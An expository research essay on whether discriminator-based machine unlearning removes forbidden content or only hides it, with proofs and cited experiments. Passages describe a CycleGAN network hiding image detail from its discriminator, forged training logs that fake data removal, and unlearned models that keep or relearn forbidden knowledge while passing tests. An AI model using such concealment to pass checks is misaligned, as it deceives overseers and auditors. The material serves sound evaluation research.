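# Training a model to fool a discriminator: is forbidden content removed or only made indistinguishable?

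## What "indistinguishable" and "absent" mean for a neural network

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a neural network after training, such as one person's photographs, a painter's style, or instructions for making a weapon. Retraining the network from scratch without the unwanted data is sure to work, but for a large model it costs too much to repeat at every request, so developers edit the trained model instead. Some methods add a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the model's forbidden material from its harmless material, while training pushes the model to make the discriminator fail. Such a method has reached its goal once the discriminator does no better than chance. It is less clear whether the forbidden material has then been removed or only made indistinguishable from the harmless material.

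Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edited an image model so that a prompt for "Grumpy Cat", an internet-famous cat with a permanent scowl, produces an ordinary cat. Here "cat" is the anchor concept, the benign concept whose images the model learns to produce in place of the forbidden ones. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, use the same pair to illustrate a method with a discriminator, which after training should no longer reliably tell which of the two prompts produced an output. This leaves open whether the model has lost Grumpy Cat or only stopped showing it.

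Either the weights no longer contain the information needed to produce that face, or they still contain all of it and the two words no longer elicit it. Papers can be unclear about which they mean. Kumari and colleagues define their task as preventing the generation of the target, which is a claim about behaviour. They also write that they want to "ablate the concept from the model weights". In context, the phrase only distinguishes their method from one that alters the generation process and leaves the weights alone, but a reader could easily take it for a claim about what the weights still contain.

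Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, explain why the ordinary cat is weak evidence that the concept was removed. A diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step, produces something coherent even for a random string of letters. A coherent picture without the forbidden concept could therefore come from a model that no longer links the phrase to anything, which is how people often read it, or from a model that steers around the concept. Lu and colleagues call the steering "guidance-based avoidance" and contrast it with "destruction-based removal", which makes the concept an unlikely output whatever the prompt.

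### Layers, representations and probes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for an input is that input's representation at that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internals of networks, reports that early layers of an image classifier respond to edges and deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. The weights stay fixed between uses, but a representation exists only while the network processes an input. Anything an image model has retained of Grumpy Cat is therefore stored in its weights, and can appear in a representation only when some input brings it out.

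To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the representation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that sorts texts by sentiment. Researchers freeze the network, collect its representations of many words, and train a probe to predict each word's part of speech from them. If the probe does well on new words, the representations carry information about parts of speech, although nobody trained the network to supply it. The network might not use that information to classify sentiment.

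Failure is harder to interpret, because low accuracy may mean that the information is missing or that the probe was too simple to extract it. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing. High accuracy can also mislead, since a flexible probe can memorise its training examples, and probes do surprisingly well even on networks with random weights. Belinkov describes a check in which the probe is trained again on shuffled labels. Only the margin over this shuffled version counts as evidence about the network. A statement such as "the information cannot be read" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which classifiers cannot read it, after how much training and on how much data.

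### The discriminator

Discriminators come from generative adversarial networks, a way of training image generators. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, usually with one small step for each network, taken in turn or simultaneously. If both networks are flexible enough, there is an equilibrium at which generated images follow exactly the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image.

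In unlearning, both sets of samples that the discriminator compares can come from the model being modified, one from forbidden prompts or texts and the other from benign ones, so neither set has to be real data. The discriminator also has to improve while the model keeps changing. An output of one half can therefore mean that no difference remains, or that this particular discriminator, at this point in its training, did not find the difference. One check is to freeze the model after removal is finished and train a new classifier on the same two sets. If the new classifier can tell them apart, the discriminator had failed to keep up with the model's changes.

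### Three comparisons

To call something indistinguishable is to compare it with something else, and work on unlearning makes three different comparisons under that one word.

The output comparison is between one model's outputs for forbidden requests and its outputs for benign ones, as in the Grumpy Cat case.

The representation comparison also stays within one model but looks at a hidden layer. Representations can differ even when outputs match, because later layers may discard a difference that earlier layers still carry. Some of these differences don't show that the model retains forbidden content. "Grumpy Cat" and "cat" are different strings, so their representations must differ at the network's input, and a probe that detects the word "grumpy" there doesn't show that the model still represents what the animal looks like. The meaning of a probe's result depends largely on which property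 it predicts and at which layer.

The forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest, on which performance should stay the same. The retraining comparison tests whether anyone could tell the edited model from a retrained one, meaning a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, the comparison is strictly speaking between the distribution of models that editing can produce and the distribution that retraining can produce.

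A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another. "Grumpy" is an ordinary English word, so an image model that had never been trained on Grumpy Cat would presumably still respond to the prompt with a scowling cat. A classifier could easily tell these pictures from those for plain "cat". An edited model that passes the output comparison perfectly, by producing random cheerful cats, would then differ visibly from a model that never learned about Grumpy Cat, and its perfect agreement with the anchor concept would reveal the editing.

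More than one retrained model could serve as the standard for comparison. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent. Their illustration deletes two circles and a star from a data set of shapes. A model retrained without those three still classifies the two circles correctly, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because stars were rare. Removing the concept of circles requires a different standard, a model trained without any circles. Similarly, deleting ten of a thousand photographs of Grumpy Cat should leave a model that draws Grumpy Cat quite well, and a method that stopped it from doing so would have removed more than untraining requires. Triantafillou and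 colleagues concede that the broader standard is hard to build, because nobody may be able to list every instance of a concept in a large data set.

Even a model trained without the forbidden content "from the start" may still retain some of it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested unlearning methods by trying to restore the forgotten classes from internal representations, and found that some methods with 0% accuracy on the forget set left those classes fully restorable. Accuracy also returned to a high level in the retrained model, which the paper attributes to representations that survived from pretraining, the long general training before a model learns its specific task. Such a retrained model is a poor standard of absence, because its pretraining included much of what it is supposed to lack.

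### Three senses of absence

Behavioural absence, the weakest sense, means only that the model did not produce the forbidden output for the prompts somebody tried. This may be enough for a product that only has to keep certain pictures off users' screens.

Representational absence is stricter than indistinguishability because it requires that no classifier of a stated kind can read the information from the model's internal states. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows the difference between the two in a model small enough to inspect completely. The model compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and then reconstructs the list. It is trained to stop reporting attribute B while still reporting attribute A. When A and B pointed in opposite directions along one axis, putting back a single saved constant in the output step restored the detection of B. Deleting the shared axis removes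 B's contribution, but it also removes A's.

Making the suppressed output for B go up again is easy, so the same paper rightly counts a detector as recovered only if its output also stays low when B is missing. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score failed this test, presumably because inputs with A, at the other end of the axis, then scored high too.

The most demanding sense concerns relearning. An ability is absent in this sense if restoring it takes at least as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Suppose the edited image model and a model trained without Grumpy Cat are both given the same twenty photographs of the animal. If the edited model learns to generate the cat in far fewer steps, something useful was left in its weights, regardless of what the probes found. The comparison is necessary because any good image model already has cats, fur and frowns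 to build on and may learn one more cat quickly. A more striking symptom is recovery without any forbidden examples. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned language models that tend to recover the forgotten content after further training on separate, harmless data, which ideally would not happen to a model retrained without that content.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish similar levels for language models: behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting. True forgetting requires a model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, in both outputs and internal representations, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves this. Equivalence is a stronger requirement than matching the retrained model's relearning speed. If editing produces the same distribution of weights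 as retraining, every later test, including relearning, must give the same results on average. Two models that relearn one task at the same speed could still differ in other ways, but relearning speed has the advantage of being measurable.

The proofs and experiments in the following sections test whether success in any of the three comparisons implies absence in any of the three senses. A discriminator's failure seems to count as success in the output or representation comparison, while the word "removed" suggests the stronger senses of absence.

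### One term for several aims

Much of the confusion starts with the name. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve it for the retraining comparison: a precisely specified forget set, and a result that is at least approximately indistinguishable from retraining without it. They find five other aims in research on language models that go by the same name:

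- Likelihood suppression makes particular outputs less probable.
- Representation obfuscation distorts internal states, so that the model becomes unreliable on the targeted inputs.
- Knowledge editing overwrites a fact or an association with a substitute.
- Behavioural refusal trains the model to decline, or to answer "I don't know".
- Inference-time intervention filters prompts and outputs, or steers generation, without touching the weights.

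Yoon and colleagues say that the categories overlap, and discriminator training is not one of them. Overwriting Grumpy Cat with cats looks most like editing. Training hidden states until a discriminator fails is probably closest to obfuscation. Neither method includes a comparison with a retrained model, so someone would have to train one to make it.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, distinguish methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to suppress it. This distinction helps in choosing a method, since a data-protection law may require removal while a filter for harmful answers does not. But it doesn't establish what a method achieves, as they also report findings that many methods intended to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

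Yoon and colleagues' strongest argument is that common scores are poor evidence of removal. One such score counts how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer, and a lower score is considered better. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero. A retrained model would often score higher, because it can still give partly correct answers from the data it was allowed to keep. The refusing model can therefore get the better score despite being further from the retrained model, which is the proper standard. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, was designed for comparison with a retrained model, yet several later papers use it without one and count failed answers instead. Such scores can also miss broader abilities that a model gained from the forget set. Suppose a developer trains a model on somebody else's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later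 remove their influence. The model may stop reproducing those solutions but still be better at mathematics for having seen them.

Yoon and colleagues accept the objection that nobody will retrain a frontier model to check a deletion request, but they say a paper should then name the best available proxy or claim a more modest goal. That seems right, and it would hold whichever terms were used. The terms are not settled, since Triantafillou and colleagues would use "untraining" for exactly the task that Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for.

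## Theory: what follows when a discriminator fails

If a perfect discriminator could not tell two sets of samples apart, the sets would follow the same distribution. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced adversarial training of generators. They were interested in generating realistic data, but the mathematics applies to any two distributions, p and q. In unlearning, p can be the distribution of a model's outputs for forbidden prompts, or of its representations of those prompts at one layer, and q the corresponding distribution for benign prompts.

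### The best possible discriminator

The discriminator D receives a sample x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from p. With equal numbers of samples from each side, its score is

V(D) = ∫ p(x) log D(x) dx + ∫ q(x) log(1 − D(x)) dx

V is higher when D's outputs are high on samples from p and low on samples from q. Training adjusts D to raise V and the model to lower it.

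The output of D at one point does not constrain its output at another, so one can find the best discriminator point by point. The task at each point is to pick the number y that maximises p log y + q log(1 − y). The derivative, p/y − q/(1 − y), is zero when p(1 − y) = qy, which gives

D∗(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A sample three times as likely under p as under q gets an output of 3/4. If the output is 1/2 everywhere, p and q are equal everywhere.

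To find the score of D∗, write m for the average distribution (p + q)/2. Then D∗ = p/2m and 1 − D∗ = q/2m, and each logarithm splits off a −log 2:

V(D∗) = −2 log 2 + ∫ p log(p/m) dx + ∫ q log(q/m) dx = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the two remaining integrals. It is zero only if p and q are identical, and it reaches its maximum of log 2 when they do not overlap. The best discriminator's score therefore lies between −log 4 (about −1.39) and 0. A model that lowers the score to −log 4 has made p and q identical.

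That conclusion requires the optimal discriminator. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for everything also scores exactly −log 4, whatever p and q are. Since V(D) is never higher than V(D∗), a real discriminator's score gives only a lower bound on the divergence, as *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) points out. Training a model against that discriminator lowers the bound but may leave the divergence unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training converges to p = q, but they assume that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator and that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Ordinary training, which takes small steps for each network, meets neither assumption.

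In unlearning, the model can produce both p and q, so it could make them equal by mapping every prompt to the same vector. This would defeat any discriminator but ruin the model. To prevent this, training needs a second objective that rewards normal performance on benign prompts.

### What an accuracy proves

Experiments usually report a classifier's accuracy, which corresponds to a different measure of distance, the total variation distance. TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of samples. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

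Suppose a classifier labels every sample in some set A "forbidden" and the rest "benign". Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is

½ p(A) + ½ (1 − q(A)) = ½ + ½ (p(A) − q(A))

The best choice of A contains every x that is more likely under p than under q, and for this set p(A) − q(A) equals the total variation distance (TV). The best possible balanced accuracy is therefore 1/2 + TV/2. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a short proof that, for any classifier, TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1.

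A classifier accuracy of 56%, about what fresh classifiers have scored in experiments, therefore proves a distance of at least 0.12. An accuracy of 50% proves only that the distance is at least 0, which is always true, and sets no upper limit. The classifier may be using the wrong feature or just the wrong cut-off. For example, a discriminator might output 0.9 for every forbidden sample and 0.8 for every benign one. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labels everything "forbidden" and scores 50%, although a cut-off of 0.85 would give 100%. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) warns that a cut-off of one half can be strongly suboptimal for this reason. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), which uses the inequality to audit synthetic data, notes that the estimate converges to the true distance if the classifier's error converges to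 the lowest possible error. A score of 50% does not show that this has happened.

The test also needs enough samples to distinguish 56% accuracy from chance. Random guessing gets at least 56 of 100 samples right about one time in seven, but practically never reaches 56% on 10,000.

A distance of 0.12 can arise in different ways. Every forbidden sample might differ slightly from the benign ones, or an image model might show the forbidden face in 12% of its pictures and draw the other 88% exactly as it does for benign prompts. The best classifier would score 56% in either case, although few people would say the face had been removed in the second.

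### Guardedness and usable information

The claim that every classifier of a certain kind must fail is stronger than the claim that one classifier failed. A representation guards a property against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family can predict the property from the representation better than a constant guess. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness using a quantity introduced in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020).

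Let C be the family, x the representation and z the property. Write H(z | x) for the lowest average logarithmic loss that any member of C achieves when it predicts z from x, and H(z) for the lowest it achieves without seeing x. The usable information is the difference:

I(x → z) = H(z) − H(z | x)

If C contains every possible function, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of statistical dependence. If C is smaller, it includes only the information that functions in C can use. The representation guards z when the usable information is zero or below some small tolerance.

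Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages. An encrypted message carries a great deal of Shannon information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, although no processing can increase the Shannon information. A network's representation that encodes a property in a highly nonlinear way may likewise hold much information about that property but little that a simple classifier can use (*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, 2026).

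Larger families support stronger claims but are harder to test. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples. The error typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples, but the error bound grows with the richness of the family. The choice of data also matters. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when a method erases a property by equalising averages on a data set, a linear probe fitted to optimality on that same data must perform at chance, so its failure there is no evidence about new data.

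For an unlearned model, the discriminator is trained to predict whether the prompt was forbidden. If it fails, that suggests this property is guarded against networks of the discriminator's size and design, but only if training found the best such network.

### What later layers can recover

Suppose no classifier at all can separate forbidden from benign prompts at some layer. Then no classifier can separate them using anything computed from that layer alone. If one could, combining it with the intervening computation would give a classifier that works at the original layer, which contradicts the assumption. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, and it applies to the model's outputs as well as to anything an outsider computes from the layer.

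This argument applies only when later layers depend on the examined layer alone. Many image generators feed the encoded prompt into several layers, and a language model processing one word also uses its representations of earlier words, so information can bypass the layer that the discriminator examined. The argument also applies only while the weights stay fixed, because further training can change the layers before the discriminator's position, after which the two distributions may differ again.

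The argument fails for a restricted family, because a linear classifier attached to a nonlinear layer is no longer linear. For example, let a and z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the representation be X = (a, az). When z is +1, X is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). When z is −1, X is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0). *LEACE* (2023), a paper on linear erasure, proves that equal class means are necessary and sufficient for no linear predictor to beat a constant guess on any convex loss. Logistic regression on X therefore ends with zero weights and outputs 1/2 for every sample. But z is the product of the two coordinates, and one more nonlinear layer can extract it, since the absolute value of their sum is 2 when z is +1 and 0 when z is −1. X therefore has one bit of Shannon information about z but zero usable information for linear predictors.

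The theorem is about loss, not accuracy, so a probe at chance does not mean that every linear rule is at chance. In this example, a line that cuts off the corner (1, 1) classifies three of the four points correctly. Its 75% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5. Logistic regression does not converge to this line because the loss on the fourth point outweighs the gain on the other three.

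Ravfogel and colleagues use a similar arrangement, with clusters in the four quadrants of a plane, to show how an erased property can leak through a classifier trained for another purpose. Researchers had hoped that erasing gender from a language model's representations would prevent the predictions of a linear classifier of, say, sentiment from revealing gender. Ravfogel and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this holds for a classifier with two classes. A classifier with four classes, however, can identify the quadrant, which fully determines the erased property.

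### When every discriminator fails

A network's representation may still contain forbidden content even if no classifier can tell forbidden prompts from benign ones. Suppose a network receives two forbidden prompts, F1 and F2, and two benign ones, B1 and B2, all equally often. It maps F1 and B1 to one vector, u, and F2 and B2 to another, v. Forbidden and benign prompts then each produce u half the time and v half the time, so every discriminator, and every fresh classifier trained on the same two labels, scores 50%. But anyone who knows that the prompt is forbidden can tell from the vector whether it is F1 or F2.

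Somebody who typed the prompt gains little from that, but the same arrangement can carry content. Suppose all four prompts are yes-or-no questions, with u for those whose correct answer is yes and v for those whose correct answer is no. A probe trained to predict the answers would get the forbidden questions exactly right. By the data-processing argument, the later layers must treat F1 exactly as they treat B1, so a model that correctly answers "yes" to B1 also correctly answers "yes" to F1. The model can therefore keep all of its forbidden knowledge even when the discriminator fails completely.

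The discriminator's labels separate forbidden items from benign ones, but the forbidden knowledge consists of differences among the forbidden items. A test of whether that knowledge is absent has to measure those differences.

He and colleagues found a related effect in chest X-rays. A hospital might share representations of the X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but want to hide which patients have a chest tube. After the researchers linearly erased the chest-tube information, an attack on all patients together did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but chest tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The effect also appeared in photographs of faces, across all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of attributes.

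They prove that when the tube and the diagnosis are correlated, linear erasure cannot hide the tube both within each diagnosis and across all patients without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis. Suppose erasure hides the tube within each diagnosis, so that the average representation is m₁ for patients with pneumothorax and m₀ for those without, whether or not they have a tube. Let β be the rate of pneumothorax among patients with a tube minus the rate among patients without one. The average representations of those two groups then differ by β(m₁ − m₀). Hiding the tube across all patients requires this difference to be zero, so if β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, which leaves no linear signal for the diagnosis.

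### Discriminators of limited size

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows how having a fixed number of weights limits a discriminator. The paper considers a generator that only repeats items from a finite list of samples drawn from an endlessly varied distribution. Once the list is somewhat longer than n/ε², a discriminator with n weights cannot tell the generator from the original distribution by more than a small margin ε. For a million weights and a margin of 0.1, that length is on the order of a hundred million items, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

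The proof is a counting argument. For any one discriminator, the average output over a long list of random samples is close to the average over the whole distribution. There are only a limited number of substantially different discriminators with n weights, so a long enough list gives a close average for all of them at once. Giving the discriminator more samples does not help it tell the list from the distribution, because its size is the constraint.

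For continuous data, the distance that the discriminator fails to detect is the largest possible: the total variation distance is 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. This is because a classifier that stored the list could check each sample against it and be right essentially every time. The difference in this construction is a lack of variety, which would do little harm in an unlearned model. The theorem does not establish whether forbidden content could go undetected in the same way, which depends on the case.

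*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a more favourable result. If weighted sums of the discriminators in a family can approximate every bounded continuous function, and each discriminator has exactly the same average output on both distributions, then the distributions are identical. The two results are compatible because this one concerns an exact match across the family, while the other concerns a small remaining margin, which is all that experiments with finite samples can establish.

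### An image hidden inside an accepted output

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a real case in which information got past a discriminator. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of images, here aerial photographs and street maps, with one network for each direction. Discriminators push each network's outputs to look like real examples, and a further objective rewards the pair for recovering the original photograph after it has been turned into a map and back.

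Chu and colleagues trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then had it convert new photographs into maps and back. The reconstructed photographs contained details that the maps did not appear to show. In one case, the system perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although that area of the map looked solid grey. The photograph-to-map network had learned to store the details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal, which became visible when the researchers amplified the contrast. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 spoiled the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

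The amplified maps looked different from real maps amplified the same way, so a classifier that focused on fine detail could probably have told them apart. The discriminator did not make the model remove the signal. A quick visual check or a test on compressed images would also have missed it.

CycleGAN's training strongly favored hiding information because it rewarded exact reconstruction. Unlearning does not directly reward keeping forbidden content, but it does reward keeping benign abilities, which may depend on some of the same information. In CycleGAN, the photograph-to-map network learned to write a hidden signal that the map-to-photograph network learned to read. When a discriminator takes its input from a middle layer of a model, the layers before and after that layer can adapt to each other in the same way.

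### Comparison with a retrained model

None of these results compares the edited model with one that never had the forget set. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) make that comparison the definition of success in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. Taking probabilities over the randomness in training and removal, they say that a method achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set T of models, every data set and every removed example,

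e^(−ε) ≤ P(edited model is in T) / P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε

A looser version allows an additional small probability δ on each side. Without δ, the edited and retrained models have identical distributions when ε = 0. When ε = 0.1, neither procedure can produce any set of models more than about 10.5% more often than the other does. By the formula for D∗, its output is then at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so if both procedures are equally likely, no test, including a relearning test, can correctly identify which one produced a model more than 52.5% of the time.

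A model's weights can be very close to those of a model retrained without the deleted data and still reveal that the data was used. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which each training example affects a single weight, and that weight stays at exactly zero if the example is missing. An approximate removal method may shrink the weight to a tiny value, but any value other than zero reveals that the example was in the training data.

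Their own method, for linear models with a convex loss, estimates how the optimal weights would change without the example and adjusts them accordingly. A random term added to the loss during the original training masks the small remaining error. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of removals. The proof requires the loss to have a single minimum, which the training loss of a deep network generally lacks.

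A model can also meet the definition of certified removal without any editing if its original training was differentially private, meaning that no single example could noticeably change the distribution of the resulting models.

### Why final weights prove nothing

A developer who has removed content from a model may need to convince others that it is gone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the final weights cannot prove this, because training with or without the forget set can produce the same weights.

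Each step in training a network averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. If a batch contains b randomly chosen examples, and σ² is the variance of the adjustment from a single one, the probability that the batch's average lies further than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With large batches, different selections of examples therefore produce almost the same step. A dishonest developer can take the record of the original training run and replace every batch that contained the example to be removed with another that has nearly the same effect. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The resulting log describes a training run that never used the example but ends at the original, unchanged weights.

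An auditor could repeat every step in the log, but would have to tolerate small mismatches because hardware varies in how it rounds numbers. Thudi and colleagues tried the substitution on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the removed example and kept the one that led closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the mismatch was around one millionth. It stayed below one ten-thousandth when they drew the substitutes from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure, and that a developer has to show that an auditable procedure ran.

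Later work makes forging look harder in practice. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites findings that forged batches usually cause larger errors than ordinary sources of randomness, and proves that suitable substitutes become very rare as the tolerance shrinks. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of unlearning designed to resist known forging attacks. Neither paper makes the final weights alone sufficient evidence of unlearning.

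The argument shows that a set of weights could have come from training on the retain set, within some tolerance, but not how likely honest retraining would be to produce them. Certified removal concerns those likelihoods, so a forged log does not satisfy it. An outsider who holds one finished model has a single draw from the distribution and cannot check the likelihoods from that, so Thudi and colleagues ask for certified methods to come with proof that the developer ran them. The weights cannot establish which data produced them, but this does not imply that the model's contents are undiscoverable. If an unlearned model still draws Grumpy Cat on request, anyone can see it.

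### Absence without indistinguishability

Absence does not imply indistinguishability either. A discriminator could still identify a model never trained on Grumpy Cat by the scowling cats it generates. The linear model in Guo and colleagues' example is a simple case. When trained without one of its examples, it has a weight of exactly zero for that example and outputs zero for the corresponding input, while its outputs for the inputs it learned are all nonzero. A classifier that checks for zeros therefore separates the missing example's input from the others perfectly.

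A language model trained on no text about a forbidden subject might respond to questions about it with vague answers or "I don't know", but answer benign questions confidently and in detail. A discriminator would detect this difference in style within a few examples. To make the model pass, a developer would have to train it to give confident, made-up answers about the forbidden subject.

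## Proofs and measurements for linear erasure: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

Linear concept erasure edits representations so that no linear classifier can use them to predict a chosen property, such as the gender of the person a text describes. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of a representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. Linear classifiers are weak discriminators, but researchers can prove that all of them fail to predict the property after erasure.

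INLP, R-LACE and LEACE do not change the network's weights. Each adds a step that alters a chosen layer's output vector before passing it on, so deleting the step restores the original network.

### INLP: one classifier at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear classifier with weights w responds only to the component of a representation x that lies along w. INLP trains such a classifier to predict the property and then deletes that component:

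x → x − w (wᵀx) / (wᵀw)

The edited vector lies in the classifier's null space, the set of vectors whose weighted sum is zero, so this classifier is useless on it. A new classifier may still succeed by using another direction. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, deletes that classifier's direction too, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than always guessing the most common class.

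A four-point data set in the appendix to *LEACE* shows why one round may not be enough. The vectors (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the property, while (1, 0) and (−1, −2) lack it. Subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives 1 for the vectors with the property and −1 for those without, so the best linear classifier has weights (−1, 1). Deleting that direction moves all four points onto the diagonal. The two with the property land at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the other two at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). On average, the points with the property are still higher on the diagonal than those without, and a cut-off at (−1, −1) classifies three of the four correctly. A second round deletes the diagonal too, which moves all four points to the origin and removes everything else the vectors contained along with the property.

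Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women and 7,500 neutral ones. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male from female words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors still scored 85.0%.

INLP deletes much more than it needs to. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that the classifier INLP used maximizes the gap between the two classes, so only the outermost points determine its direction. They instead deleted the direction that joins the two class means. One such projection did what took INLP 10 to 15, although a nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6%. INLP had done better on a test of word similarity, but adding random projections after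 their single one produced the same improvement, so it had little to do with gender.

### R-LACE: a game over which directions to delete

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, turned the task into a game. One player picks the weights θ of a linear predictor. The other picks an orthogonal projection Q that deletes k directions:

min over θ, max over Q: Σ loss(yₙ, θᵀQxₙ)

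Here xₙ is a representation and yₙ is its label. This is a very restricted form of training against a discriminator, because the only way to hide the property is to choose which k directions to delete.

If the predictor is a linear regression, the game has an exact solution. The best direction to delete is the covariance between the representation and the label. Afterwards, the predictor's error equals the variance of the label, as if it had no input. INLP starts with the best predictor's direction, which is generally different. In the four-point example, the covariance points along (0, 1). Deleting the second coordinate leaves each class with the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so one round is enough and the first coordinate is unchanged.

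Ravfogel and colleagues found no such formula for classification, so they searched for the best projection. This search is unstable because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE, the "relaxed" version, also allows these averages. It improves θ and Q in alternating steps and moves Q back into the permitted set after each one. On the GloVe vectors, deleting a single direction with R-LACE reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20 directions.

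The same paper compares R-LACE with ordinary adversarial training. The researchers trained BERT, a language model that computes representations of text, to predict people's professions from short biographies while a discriminator was trained to predict their gender from those representations. The discriminator's accuracy ended up close to chance, but newly trained classifiers predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. When the researchers instead trained BERT without a discriminator and used R-LACE to delete one direction from its representations, linear classifiers scored 54.6%, about the same as always guessing the more common gender (53.5%).

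R-LACE can also make a property unpredictable without removing it. Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels of small photographs of faces. To prevent a linear classifier from detecting glasses, the method put something like sunglasses on every face. The classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of always guessing the more common class, because a feature shared by every picture couldn't distinguish the faces that originally had glasses from those that didn't.

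### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the search with a formula. The formula rests on a proof that three conditions are equivalent. Let X be the representation of a random input, let Z be 1 if the input has the property and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that Z is 1. The conditions are:

- Linear guardedness: for every convex loss, no linear predictor f(x) = wᵀx + b has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.
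- Equal class means: E[X | Z = 1] = E[X | Z = 0].
- Zero cross-covariance: Cov(X, Z) = 0 in every coordinate.

A loss is convex if its curve bends upwards as the prediction changes, as with squared error or the logistic loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss at the average prediction.

If the two class means are equal, no linear predictor f can do better than a constant, which establishes linear guardedness. By Jensen's inequality, f's average loss on each class is at least the loss from giving every member of that class the class's average score. Because f is linear, this average score is f applied to the class mean, so it is the same for both classes. A constant predictor that outputs this score therefore does at least as well as f.

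Now assume linear guardedness and consider the logistic loss. The best constant prediction gives every input the probability p. If no linear predictor does better, then moving the weights w slightly away from zero cannot lower the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to w must be zero there. That derivative is

E[(p − Z) X] = p E[X] − E[ZX] = −Cov(X, Z)

and so the cross-covariance is zero.

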